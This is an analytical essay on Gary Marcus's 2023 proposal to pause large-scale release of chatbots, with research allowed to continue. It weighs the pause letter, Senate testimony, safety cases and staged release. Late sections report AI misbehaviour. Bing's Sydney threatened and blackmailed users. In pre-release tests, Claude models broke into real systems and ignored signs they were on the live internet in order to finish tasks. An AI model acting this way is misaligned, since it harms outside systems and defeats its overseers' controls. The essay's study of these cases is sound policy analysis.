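# Gary Marcus's proposal to pause the mass release of large language models while research continues

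## What Marcus signed in March 2023 and what he asked for instead

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and the founder of an AI company he sold to Uber. For most of the decade before 2023, he wrote about the technical weaknesses of the systems that now run chatbots. He turned to policy in February 2023, when he and a Canadian member of parliament proposed that governments pause the release of new chatbots to hundreds of millions of people but let research on them continue under rules. A month later he signed a far more famous request, an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of bigger models. The two requests are easy to confuse, and Marcus himself did not always distinguish between them.

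A large language model is an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. In written testimony excerpted on beSpacific's *Oversight of A.I.* page, Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, compared these models to the autocomplete on a phone, only much larger and more complex. Marcus granted in an interview with the magazine Communications of the ACM that the models are extremely good at approximating how people use language, but he doesn't think that approximating a function amounts to learning it. In practice, a model can write fluently whether or not what it writes is true.

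Training is the computation that builds a model from data. Deployment means making the model available for use, though Marcus mainly uses the word for release to the public at very large scale. Months can pass between the two. Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that OpenAI had tested GPT-4, then its newest model, for more than six months between training and release, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush transcript of the session.

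So anyone who wants to pause AI has to choose between pausing training and pausing deployment. A pause on training prevents bigger models, but the public keeps using the ones already released. Labs that stop deploying can still build and study new models while the public waits for them.

### Sydney and the February essay

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January more than 100 million people were using it, according to Murray, writing for the University of California, Irvine. In February Microsoft released a new version of Bing with a chatbot known inside the company as Sydney. About a week later the chatbot made headlines for messages that threatened users with harm and blackmail and spoke of escaping. Kevin Roose of The New York Times, who had at first written of his awe at the product, talked with the chatbot for two hours, during which it declared its love for him and pushed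 him to divorce his wife.

Marcus seems to have been shaken more by Microsoft's response than by the output of its chatbot, Sydney. He told the Senate in May that he had expected systems like this to make things up, and had said so in an essay before GPT-4 came out. He had also seen Microsoft take down an earlier chatbot, Tay, after it began producing racist abuse in 2016, and Meta withdraw a model called Galactica, but Microsoft kept Sydney on the market. Marcus testified that in Microsoft's place he would have withdrawn it temporarily, and that the company's failure to do so was his "wake up call". He said he switched from technical writing to policy in the middle of that February.

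This led to an essay, *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, which Marcus published later the same month with Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian MP and former cabinet minister. They listed what had gone wrong in only a few weeks. A science fiction publisher had stopped taking submissions because it was swamped with machine-written stories. Colleges were scrambling to deal with plagiarism. The chatbot company Replika had changed its policies after the Sydney affair, which acutely distressed some of its users. Almost everything on the list happened because many people had the product at once, and very little of it would have happened if the same models had stayed in a laboratory.

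They then set out three options for governments:

1. Keep the status quo, and trust the companies to sort themselves out.
2. Ban the new systems outright. They took this option from the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who had urged AI companies to shut down their research.
3. Allow controlled research, and pause large-scale deployment until there is an effective framework for ensuring safety.

Marcus and Rempel Garner rejected the first because they had seen with social media that big technology companies often disregard consequences, and because Microsoft and Google were now racing to release poorly vetted products. They rejected the second because a ban on studying AI could deprive humanity of large advances in science and medicine. They chose the third, which they called the "Goldilocks choice". They cited drug trials and research ethics boards as precedents and wanted severe penalties for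 misuse.

Marcus and Rempel Garner wanted research to continue under rules on ethics and safety, with something like the review that publicly funded research on people already goes through. They did not say how long the pause on releases would last or who would decide that the framework was good enough to end it. They asked governments to take charge of releases but conceded, awkwardly for their proposal, that most governments lacked the nimbleness, "or frankly knowledge", to match the speed of AI development.

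### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with funding from Elon Musk, published its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) in the last week of March. The letter's central demand was that all AI labs immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover every key actor. If the labs did not act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors and strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked for new regulatory authorities and for liability when AI causes harm.

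They said explicitly that they did not want to stop AI development in general. They also did not ask any company to withdraw a model or hold back one it had finished training.

Over 1,000 people had signed by 29 March, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as Hendrix (2023) reported in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*. Marcus also signed. In a short post that day, he said that he had not helped draft the letter and that there were things in it to fuss over. It was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", or how anyone would know, since OpenAI had published no details of the model's architecture or training data. That is a serious problem for a pause that outsiders are supposed to be able to verify. Marcus still backed the letter's "spirit", by which he meant proceeding with caution until people better understood the risks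 and benefits.

Marcus explained his concerns in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, an essay he posted just before the letter became public. The letter warned of nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, but Marcus wrote that he still did not think language models had much to do with superintelligence. His near-term worry was what he called "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems with growing access to other software, used by enormous numbers of people, including criminals. He argued that power mattered more than intelligence, and that power often depends on access. His position did not change when Altman and others signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction from AI at the end of May, and he did not add his name, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023).

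A six-month halt to training does little about mediocre AI. GPT-4 and Sydney had already been released, and the letter's terms would have left them available. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and former White House adviser, told Hendrix that he liked the idea of a pause, but that a good one would include systems already in use, and he did not see that in the letter. Marcus's February proposal, as he and Rempel Garner worded it, would not have recalled those systems either, but it did apply to mass release, the stage at which, by his account, the harm begins.

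Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said the letter was "dripping with AI hype", and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton suspected that it would help the companies it was meant to restrain. Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that four AI experts whose work the letter cited had voiced concern about it. Marcus replied in *The Open Letter Controversy*, where he conceded little beyond the point about hype. He wrote that people should judge the letter by its contents and not by Musk's involvement, and that many signatories worried at least as much about short-term risks as about long-term ones. He also argued that the request was modest, "only for a brief pause on one very specific project" whose technology had known risks and no known solutions.

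In the post, Marcus defended the training pause on its merits and complained that most critics had failed to propose an alternative. He did not mention that he had published one himself the month before, although he did write that systems companies were rolling out "at unprecedented scale" needed to be reined in.

A week later he was a little less sure of the pause. In Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023), he said the idea of the letter was to take "a little time" while society worked out what rules it needed. Asked about precedents, he mentioned biologists' voluntary pauses on cloning and some kinds of heritable genetic alteration. But he was not sure the AI companies would agree to one, and he acknowledged that slowing down was not in their short-term interest.

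### From training to deployment

By May Marcus openly preferred his own version. "I actually wrote my own pause letter, so to speak," he told David Marchese in *How Do We Ensure an A.I. Future That Allows for Human Thriving?* (The New York Times, 2023), explaining that he and Rempel Garner had called for a pause on deployment, not research. A company that wanted to reach, say, 100 million people would first have to make a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for that use. Marcus also cited a YouGov poll in which 69 percent of people supported a pause in AI development. He took it as a sign that politicians of both parties might act, though he admitted it was not the most scientific of polls.

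He went further in another interview the same week, saying he doubted the letter's pause would make a difference and had signed mainly to stand with others who were worried about AI. He would rather see companies stop deploying new models or iterating on current ones. A freeze on iteration is broader than anything in the February essay. It would stop the frequent updates companies make to chatbots already on sale, presumably including some that make them safer.

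On 16 May Marcus testified beside Altman and Christina Montgomery of IBM before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Late in the session Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, brought up the letter, which he described as a call for a six-month moratorium on any further AI development, and asked whether the signatories were right.

Marcus first corrected Hawley, saying that the letter covered only systems like GPT-5 and asked for more research on trustworthy and safe AI. Hawley then asked whether Marcus wanted a moratorium of six months or more on anything beyond GPT-4. Marcus answered that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". Hawley said he was asking for his opinion now. Marcus replied that the moratorium to focus on was on "deployment until we have good safety cases". He said of training the next model, "I don't know that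 we need to pause that particular project." Hawley checked that deployment meant making a system available to the public. Marcus confirmed that it did and said, "So you pause that." He added that he was concerned about systems that reach something like 100 million people without any external review.

Seven weeks earlier, Marcus had defended the brief pause on "one very specific project" as a reasonable request that critics were misreading. Now he said he did not know that the project needed pausing. He had endorsed the letter's spirit, with reservations about its wording, on the day it came out, so "spiritually" was not an excuse he invented for the senators. But his post answering the critics went well beyond endorsing its spirit.

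Altman and Montgomery both declined to endorse a pause on development, and the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, warned that the rest of the world would not wait. Marcus spoke next and said that, "without militating for any sort of pause," he wanted to emphasize the difference between research, which the United States surely needed to keep pace with its rivals, and deployment at massive scale. He said companies could release things to a million people or ten million, but not to a hundred million or a billion.

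Taken literally, this contradicts what he had told Hawley a few minutes before, because a moratorium on deployment is a sort of pause. More likely, "pause" had by then become shorthand for the halt to building that the letter asked for. Blumenthal had just objected to a "flat stop sign", and Marcus was assuring him that he was not asking for one. The second half of Marcus's sentence repeats his February proposal in softer form. Still, a listener could reasonably have been unsure whether he wanted the government to stop anything.

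Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said more bluntly that there would be no pause, because no body existed to enforce one and the companies were in a race. Marcus agreed: "I don't think it's a realistic thing in the world." He said he had signed to call attention to how serious the problems were, and to push for more work on trustworthy AI instead of a bigger version of something already known to be unreliable. The letter did not stop companies working towards more powerful models. Max Tegmark, who organised it, said that September that he too had not expected it to (The Guardian, 2023).

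Marcus had now given three reasons for signing: to buy time, to stand with other worried people, and to draw attention. He may well have meant all three, but only the first depends on a pause happening, and he had dropped that reason by the time he spoke to Booker.

Booker's reasons also count against Marcus's own proposal. Companies are racing to release models as well as to build them, and in May 2023 no US agency had the power to block a chatbot's release. Marcus did not tell Booker why a pause on deployment would work any better. The closest he came to an answer was earlier in the hearing, when he asked Senator John Kennedy for a safety review before widespread release, like the one new drugs go through, and for an agency that could recall products afterwards.

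## How a pause on large-scale release would work

Four weeks after the hearing, Marcus (2023), in *Replies to Senate Queries*, gave senators a fuller account of the review he had asked Kennedy for. He never laid out the whole process in one place, but those answers and the official record of the hearing together give a sequence that runs roughly like this:

1. A developer that wants to try a system on a small number of people for research registers it. Marcus wanted few requirements at this stage.
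2. Before releasing the system at large scale, the company submits a safety case.
3. Outside experts examine the case. They can ask for more data and demand further safeguards, and independent scientists get access to the system itself.
4. Someone (Marcus did not specify who) decides whether the benefits outweigh the harms. The company gets a licence only if they do.
5. After release, auditors keep checking the system for problems such as bias and medical misinformation, and the government makes companies cooperate.
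6. An agency that monitors systems in use can call one back.

How much of this a company has to go through depends on its number of users. At the hearing, Marcus said off the cuff that ten million users would be acceptable and a hundred million would be too many without outside review, which leaves a wide gap in between. He hoped a smaller release might expose the risks in time to "close the barn doors before the horses leave". The June answers contain no figures and seem stricter, since the light treatment covers only small deployments for research, which excludes a company selling a chatbot to five million people.

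Altman told the same hearing that the government could license models trained with more than a certain amount of computation or, preferably, models with particular abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. Marcus's threshold, based on the number of users, is easier to apply, because a company usually knows how many customers it has, whereas researchers can argue for months about what a model can do. But user numbers measure only exposure, so a very dangerous model with few users would fall below the threshold.

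Marcus wanted the US agency to sit at Cabinet level, with an international body alongside it. He thought there were too many risks, and the subject was moving too fast, for existing agencies to handle separately. As a starting point, he suggested the organisation chart of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with a commissioner at the top and directors for different kinds of AI or different risks. He said he was no expert on how to structure agencies. Hawley suggested letting injured people sue instead. Marcus didn't want to rule out lawsuits, but noted that they can take a decade or more.

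Blumenthal, a former prosecutor and state attorney general, warned that companies would "run circles around" a new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. When TechCrunch asked where impartial reviewers would come from, Marcus answered that 100,000 computer scientists had some relevant expertise and not all of them worked for Google or Microsoft. He admitted that finding enough of them and giving them a reason to review models was a real worry.

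The pause would last until such a review system existed, because no company could pass the review without an agency to carry it out. Congress would therefore control how long the pause lasted. Marcus did not say, either at the hearing or in June, who should read safety cases in the meantime. Once the system existed, a company waiting for approval would not usually be called "paused", just as a drug company in the same position is not.

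### What goes into a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the use of safety cases for AI, traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope describes the system, who can use it and the conditions under which the argument holds. The objectives define what counts as safe enough. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, so the burden of proof is on the developer.

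Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary AI system open to anyone with a free online account. The objective is to keep the system's chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million per year. They argue that the model isn't capable enough to do such damage even if it tried. The evidence includes test results, a report from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how much more capable it might become after release. The case covers a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, plus a limited amount of further training. Beyond those limits, the developer has to write a new case.

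A reviewer needs to know what would make such an argument fail. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp, with a list of "defeaters", or things that could undo a claim. The case's conclusion is that someone could argue that the agent is safe to deploy once the planned controls and evidence exist. It doesn't conclude that the agent is safe to deploy now, because the decision at this stage is only whether to fund more work.

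The purpose of a real safety case can be less clear. Google DeepMind wrote one arguing that its models were unable to scheme, which roughly means pursuing hidden goals of their own. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), external reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research. Marcus's proposal would at least make the purpose clear, since the licence would depend on the case.

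It is harder to say whether the safety cases would be any good. Critics in other industries say that safety cases give false assurance because adequate ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats as an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as AI.

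The sketch also covers less than Marcus wanted. It deals with catastrophes because AI companies' own safety policies concentrate on those. A chatbot could meet the sketch's objective and still behave as Sydney did. Buhl and colleagues note that developers could write safety cases for other risks, but those other risks were Marcus's main concern. His examples to the senators included bad medical advice and a chatbot that advised a person pretending to be 13 on how to deceive her parents about going away with a 31-year-old man. He also wanted companies to show that the benefits outweighed the harms, but the sketch does not consider benefits.

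### What a staged release would reveal

Some of the evidence could come from smaller releases. Marcus described the sequence to TechCrunch as a trial, a discussion of costs and benefits, another trial, and then release at large scale if the benefits outweigh the risks.

A hypothetical example shows the benefit of releasing in stages. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in five million, and users' risks are independent. With N users, the expected number of cases is N/5,000,000, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000,000)^N, or very nearly 1 − e^(−N/5,000,000).

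| Users | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10 million | 2 | 86% |
| 100 million | 20 | practically certain |
| 1 billion | 200 | practically certain |

A release to ten million people would result in about two cases, which would probably expose the problem. If a company went straight to a hundred million people, there would be about twenty cases.

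A release to a million users would probably reveal no rare harms, even if the system causes them. If none of the million came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, which would mean about 300 cases among a hundred million users. Rare harms would therefore be detected mainly at the ten-million-user stage.

All of this assumes that somebody notices each case and connects it with the chatbot. If only one case in ten is detected, the chance of a warning with ten million users is 18 percent, the same as with one million users when every case is detected. Marcus's audits would help, and so might the licences and watermarks he proposed in June so that investigators could trace harm to a system.

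Other harms may take years to appear, however many people take part in a trial. Marcus told the senators that chatbots could shape people's opinions without their noticing, and Altman worried that users would think less critically about a model's answers as models improved. A three-month trial with ten million people could easily miss such effects.

The assumption of independence also fails when one user can hurt many other people. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, the first million users may well include a person who would use it that way. The trial itself would then be dangerous, so the testing has to happen before any outsider gets access. Marcus's own example was Auto-GPT, open-source software that let AI systems access the internet and source code. Someone built it within weeks of OpenAI adding plugins to ChatGPT. Marcus wanted an outside agency to be sure about the cybersecurity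 risks before anyone released a product like that. But software from an unknown developer starts with no users, so a threshold based on the number of users would catch it late, if ever.

Some harms appear only when nearly everyone has the product. The science fiction publisher that stopped taking submissions could have coped with a few machine-written stories. Marcus made a similar point about misinformation when he told Hawley he thought the law had no real way to deal with billions of false items, as opposed to individual ones. A trial with one percent of the eventual users might cause only problems too minor for anyone to report.

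OpenAI also favored releasing its systems in stages. Altman told Senator Chris Coons that releasing systems while they were still weak gave people and institutions time to understand and adjust to them, and that building a very powerful system in secret and then releasing it all at once would not go well. Under his approach, each stage is a new model released to the public, whereas Marcus would release the same model to growing numbers of people. OpenAI's method can reveal the effects of full-scale use while the models are still weak, but it tests them on the whole public.

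### The comparison with drug trials

Marcus modeled the stages of release on medicine. In June he called something like clinical trials the "most appropriate and measured approach" to large-scale release, and he also compared the outside review to academic peer review. He kept the medical model in his slides for a seminar at the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, which combined FDA-style approval with government-backed audits after release. According to GeekWire, he later told a Seattle audience that the Federal Aviation Administration could also be a model.

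People who study AI in medicine have since found a weakness in the comparison with drugs. Handler (2025) writes in *AI's Rapid Rise in Medicine Sparks a Call for Guardrails* that a pill behaves the same way whoever takes it, so regulators can evaluate it before it goes on sale. An AI tool that warns of sepsis may work perfectly in one hospital and fail in another with different staffing. Developers may also update it every week, so the version that researchers tested may no longer exist by the end of a trial. Handler slightly overstates how consistent pills are, since they affect people differently, but their chemistry does not change.

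Angus, Khera and colleagues (2025) go further in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the report that Handler was summarising. They say that nobody can fully evaluate a tool's effects on health until it is widely used, because those effects depend on the interface, the users' training and the setting. Testing every reasonable use of one tool might take several randomised trials, and a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone could list. Even a narrow question can require a very large study. Researchers had to enrol more than 400,000 people to find out whether a tool could detect an irregular heartbeat from smartwatch data.

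If some of the proof that a system is safe can come only from wide use, a company can't fully prove safety before wide release. This is a serious problem for a pause that lasts until the company has done so, because a strict regulator would never allow the release.

The best reply is that Marcus proposed checks after release as well as approval before it. "We need both predeployment and postdeployment," he told Senator Peter Welch, and his June answers include audits after release. A chatbot is also easier to assess than Handler's description suggests, because the underlying model normally stays fixed until the company replaces it. A regulator can require notice and a new review when that happens. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes the safety case as a document for a system's whole life, from the start of development to retirement.

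Angus and colleagues want evaluation and monitoring throughout a tool's life, and they do not reject testing before release. One of them, Tina Hernandez-Boussard, helped develop a framework that adapts the four phases of clinical research to AI in health systems, according to Clinical Leader (2026).

However, this reply makes every approval provisional, valid only for a certain version and a certain number of people, and it relies mostly on the audits. Angus and colleagues think that comprehensive evaluation and monitoring of medical AI would probably be prohibitively expensive with current methods. They quote Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, who doesn't believe that any US health system can validate an AI algorithm in clinical use.

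The FDA's oversight is also looser than Marcus implied. The agency regulates some medical AI as devices, which it can clear without proof that they improve patients' outcomes. In January 2026 it relaxed its requirements for software that supports clinical decisions, so many generative AI tools could reach clinics without FDA vetting, according to STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026).

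In *FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a research group, recommends learning from the FDA rather than treating it as a model to copy. One lesson is that drug regulation produces information as well as safer products. This may be the strongest part of the comparison, because even if an AI agency made mediocre decisions, outsiders would learn things about these systems that companies now keep to themselves.

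### What Marcus left open

Marcus defined the threshold as a number of people, but AI companies also sell access to other businesses, and hundreds of products may use one model. If each product counts separately, perhaps none reaches the threshold. The AI Now Institute distinguishes the "users" of AI, the organisations that buy it, from the "subjects" they use it on. A hospital is one user by that definition, however many patients it has. Harm can also reach people who are neither, such as a law professor Marcus told the senators about, whom a chatbot had falsely accused of sexual harassment.

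Marcus was also unclear about whether updates count as releases. A company that changes its chatbot every week can't write a new safety case every week. But if updates never count, a company could get approval for a modest model and then swap in a much stronger one. The expiry rule that Buhl and colleagues sketch is a sensible compromise, since it lets a company improve its model up to a stated margin before it must write a new case. But the agency would then have to measure what models can do, which it could avoid if it only counted users.

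Marcus also did not say how safe a chatbot must be before its release. His test was that benefits should outweigh harms, but he gave no way to compare the two. Twenty serious injuries among a hundred million users might be acceptable if the chatbot also catches thousands of missed diagnoses, but unacceptable if people use it mostly for entertainment. Drug regulators mostly weigh benefits and harms to the same patient, whereas a chatbot may help its user and harm someone else.

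The scheme works least well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can reliably count their users or take the copies back, so neither the threshold nor the recall power can be applied. Marcus told TechCrunch that Meta had been "a little bit careless" with its model LLaMA, which he called one of the genies already out of the bottle. He thought the right approach probably included a fair degree of open source, with some limits on what people could do with it.

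Under Marcus's June scheme, a developer could register an open-weight model as a small research release, and the model could then spread to millions of machines. To prevent this, regulators would have to treat publishing the weights as a large-scale release from the first day. Marcus did not propose such a rule in the interview or in his June answers, and it would restrict independent scientists most, whose access to these systems he wanted to widen.

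## Why restrict release and not research

Marcus wanted to protect scientists' access to AI systems because he thought only research would produce systems worth trusting. That belief is part of a longer argument for restricting release. He never set the argument out in order, but it goes roughly like this:

1. The damage an AI system can do depends mainly on how much power people give it, and much less on its intelligence. Current systems are unreliable, so giving them power is dangerous.
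2. A system gains power as more people use it.
3. Scientists need to do research to build more trustworthy systems, and the United States needs research to keep pace with its rivals.
4. So governments should restrict large-scale release and let research go on.

### Power and unreliability

Marcus argued that power matters more than intelligence, since a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. In the same essay, he wrote that language models hadn't posed much of a problem while they were a lab curiosity. But by March 2023, criminals had heard of them and companies were connecting them to the outside world. One start-up, Adept, had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software.

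That essay contains two measures of power, the number of people who use a system and the system's own access to the world. The deployment pause is based only on the first. This makes sense for a chatbot that can only talk, because it affects the world through the people who read it. But a system that can send emails and run code could do a lot of damage with one user. Marcus was aware of this but still based his threshold on the number of users. At a U.S. Senate hearing in May 2023, he said that letting these tools search the internet was probably fine, but that he worried about "more intrusive things", such as ordering equipment (*Senate Hearing 118-037*).

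Marcus's argument for research came from his low opinion of the existing technology. In June 2023 he told senators that generative AI was a poor basis for systems that could reason about human values, and he asked the government to fund alternatives. If he was right, a ban on research would leave everyone with the unreliable systems they already had. This is a good reason to protect work on new kinds of AI, but it only weakly supports letting a company train a bigger chatbot, which Marcus expected to have the same faults. He had to rely on the argument about rivals to defend that training.

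Marcus wanted rules for research too, though lighter ones than for release, and he said little about what they would be. In their February essay, he and Rempel Garner wrote of "controlled AI research", and in written testimony in May he faulted OpenAI for not submitting to independent review before training its models. He also told Blumenthal that researchers had yet to invent some of the basic methods for self-improving AI, and that "we might want to discourage" some of them.

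The computer scientist Scott Aaronson questioned the premise about unreliability in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*. He was spending the year at OpenAI but wrote only for himself. He was puzzled by people who signed the pause letter while still belittling the models. If GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid, he asked, shouldn't GPT-5 be smarter and therefore safer? On that reasoning, companies should build GPT-5 as quickly as they could.

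This objection is a good one against a pause on training but much weaker against Marcus's proposal, which would let OpenAI train GPT-5 and then ask the company to show that it was safer before a hundred million people got it. A smarter model can also do more harm in total. If it makes half as many mistakes per task but people give it four times as many tasks, the number of mistakes doubles. The mistakes may also be worse, since people trust better models with more important work.

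Aaronson also asked whether the same reasoning would have justified pausing the printing press, radio and the internet. Perhaps it would have, but none of them spread as fast as ChatGPT, which reached 100 million people in about two months.

### Objections at the hearing

After questioning Marcus about the pause letter, Hawley asked Altman whether he would stop development for six months. Altman said that "the frame of the letter is wrong". He thought the important things were audits, red teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses) and safety standards that a model must pass before training. He didn't know what everyone would do after stopping for six months, and asked whether they would stop for another six. (Hendrix's rush transcript prints this answer under Hawley's name, but the official record attributes it to Altman.)

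Marcus could easily answer the complaint about the calendar, because his pause would end when companies had good safety cases, whatever the date. The point about training is more awkward for him, because Altman, who ran the company Marcus most obviously wanted to restrain, was asking for a check at an earlier stage than the one Marcus had just recommended to Hawley. But Marcus had no reason to oppose the earlier check, since he had already complained about the lack of review before training, and a government can check a model at both stages.

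Altman also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. By his own account, the pause letter would have had little effect on the company in the short run. A freeze on new releases would have affected the products it was selling. This suggests that OpenAI would have found a release freeze harder to accept than a training pause, though it doesn't make Altman wrong about standards.

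Marcus answered Blumenthal's warning about rivals by saying that research could continue while companies held back mass release. This assumes that a country can restrict release without slowing research, which is true to some extent. If senators are worried about foreign weapons or scientific discoveries, the number of Americans who chat with a model matters little.

However, companies use the money from released models to build the next ones, and they learn from their users. Altman told Blumenthal that people could opt out of having OpenAI train on their ChatGPT data, which implies that it could train on everyone else's. A long pause on release would reduce both the money and the data, while a foreign company kept its own customers. Marcus's threshold would still allow a company ten million users, which limits the damage but doesn't remove it.

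When Altman told Senator Welch that an agency might slow American industry enough for China or someone else to make faster progress, Marcus said he fully agreed. He also warned that big companies might capture the agency and end up with rules only they could afford to follow. Unlike a licence for every model, a threshold based on the number of users helps avoid this because it leaves most small companies alone.

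Altman's argument for releasing systems while they are still weak is a stronger objection to a deployment pause than to a training pause. He told Coons that putting systems in contact with reality this way was the only way he had seen a technology of this magnitude turn out very well. If companies stop releasing models but keep building them, the gap between what the labs have and what the public has seen will grow, and people may get several years of progress at once when the pause ends.

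Marcus's best answer is that ten million users are enough to show how a model behaves in real use. In their February essay, Marcus and Rempel Garner also wrote that disturbing incidents with the chatbot Sydney had occurred months before its formal public launch. Microsoft didn't need a mass release to learn that the chatbot misbehaved. It probably knew already, they wrote, and released the product anyway. In that case at least, the company lacked a reason to act on what it had learned, and an agency with power over releases could have given it one.

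### Regulating uses instead

Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, argued for intervening later, when someone uses AI for a particular purpose. People can use a wrench to assemble a desk or build an airplane, she wrote, and the rules for those products depend mainly on how the products are used, not on the wrench. She wanted strict rules for systems that support decisions on credit, housing or employment, and lighter ones for a chatbot that recommends restaurants. She saw no need for a six-month pause, because the systems were "within our control today".

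Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii said that the same AI tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so she didn't see how a regulator could tell the uses apart. Booker added that nobody knew what all of the highest-risk uses would be. Unlike a wrench, a general-purpose chatbot can do thousands of things on the day of its release, and no official can list them in advance.

Under questioning from Booker, Montgomery agreed that she could envision the need for a specialised agency. But in an opinion piece for The Hill after the hearing, Montgomery (2023) urged Congress to make better use of what it already had and "not create something new from scratch".

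Her approach covers cases that Marcus's threshold misses, such as a bank that uses an AI system to turn down thousands of loan applicants. But rules for high-risk uses would not have helped the science fiction publisher that had to stop taking submissions. Writing a short story is a very low-risk use, and the trouble came from the number of people doing it.

Governments can regulate both uses and releases, and Marcus wanted them to. When Blumenthal asked which areas needed especially strict rules, Marcus named medical and psychiatric advice. Montgomery wrote that AI was not "some fun experiment that should be conducted on society", which is close to Marcus's complaint about how companies were releasing it.

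### Danger before release

People who fear losing control of AI have a different worry, that a system might do harm before it is released. In July 2023, Russell told the same subcommittee that he studied how people could keep power forever over systems that would eventually be more powerful than they are (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). If such a system can break into other computers, it can do so while the company is still testing it. In May, Altman had said that he saw no sign yet that training the next model would itself be dangerous, "but that may happen".

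Some evidence came three years later. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests before release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment covering four incidents. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One of the four models was an internal research model.

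The next month, Anthropic described another group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models had taken actions they shouldn't have on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier four.

None of this required the public to use the models, so a deployment pause would not have prevented it. The pause might even make such incidents more common, because a company needs evidence for its safety case and gets much of it by testing what its models can do, including whether they can break into computers.

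The remedies also applied to testing and training. Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations in October. It had also paused some training, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026). A government could require isolated test environments as part of the "controlled" research in Marcus's February essay. The simple registration he suggested in June for small research deployments would not have been enough.

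These incidents are not the loss of control that Russell fears. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, coordinated with each other or tried to hide their actions. The models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that the company puts on its released models, and in some cases they tried to stop the task. Anthropic was worried because the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and would do harm to finish the exercise.

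Marcus's theory explains part of this well. The models had unreliable judgment, and someone had accidentally given them power by connecting them to the internet. But breaking into a real company's systems also takes skill, and a mediocre model with the same connection would probably have failed. It was reasonable to say in 2023 that intelligence was not the critical variable for a chatbot, but intelligence helps determine how much a system that acts by itself can do with its access.

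In 2023, Marcus called the unreliability of language models "inherent". Newer models have reduced this form of unreliability but not eliminated it. Anthropic built a simulated test that recreated parts of the incidents. Claude Mythos 5, whose behaviour had worried the company most, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about how far such simulations reflect the real world, but models willing to take such actions even 30 percent of the time are far from trustworthy.

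The incidents also weaken the case for relying on review before release. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. If the company had based a safety case on that auditing, outside experts could have read the whole document and still missed the problem. They might have had a better chance of finding it with access to the model itself, which Marcus wanted them to have.

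### How long research can stay exempt

The exemption for research looks safer if very powerful AI is far away, and in 2023 Marcus thought it probably was. While discussing jobs at the hearing, he said of human-level AI, "maybe let's say it's 50 years". He offered this figure loosely, having just said that nobody knew whether AI would take 10 years or 100 to replace human work on a large scale. He later told Blumenthal that much more self-improvement could come in two years or in 20.

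Other researchers were less relaxed. Two months later, Bengio (2023) told the subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that he and many other leading researchers had revised their estimates of when AI would reach human levels of broad competence, which people had previously thought was decades or even centuries away.

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027. The scenario could easily be wrong, but it is relevant to Marcus's proposal because it depends on AI speeding up AI research, which he wanted to leave comparatively free.

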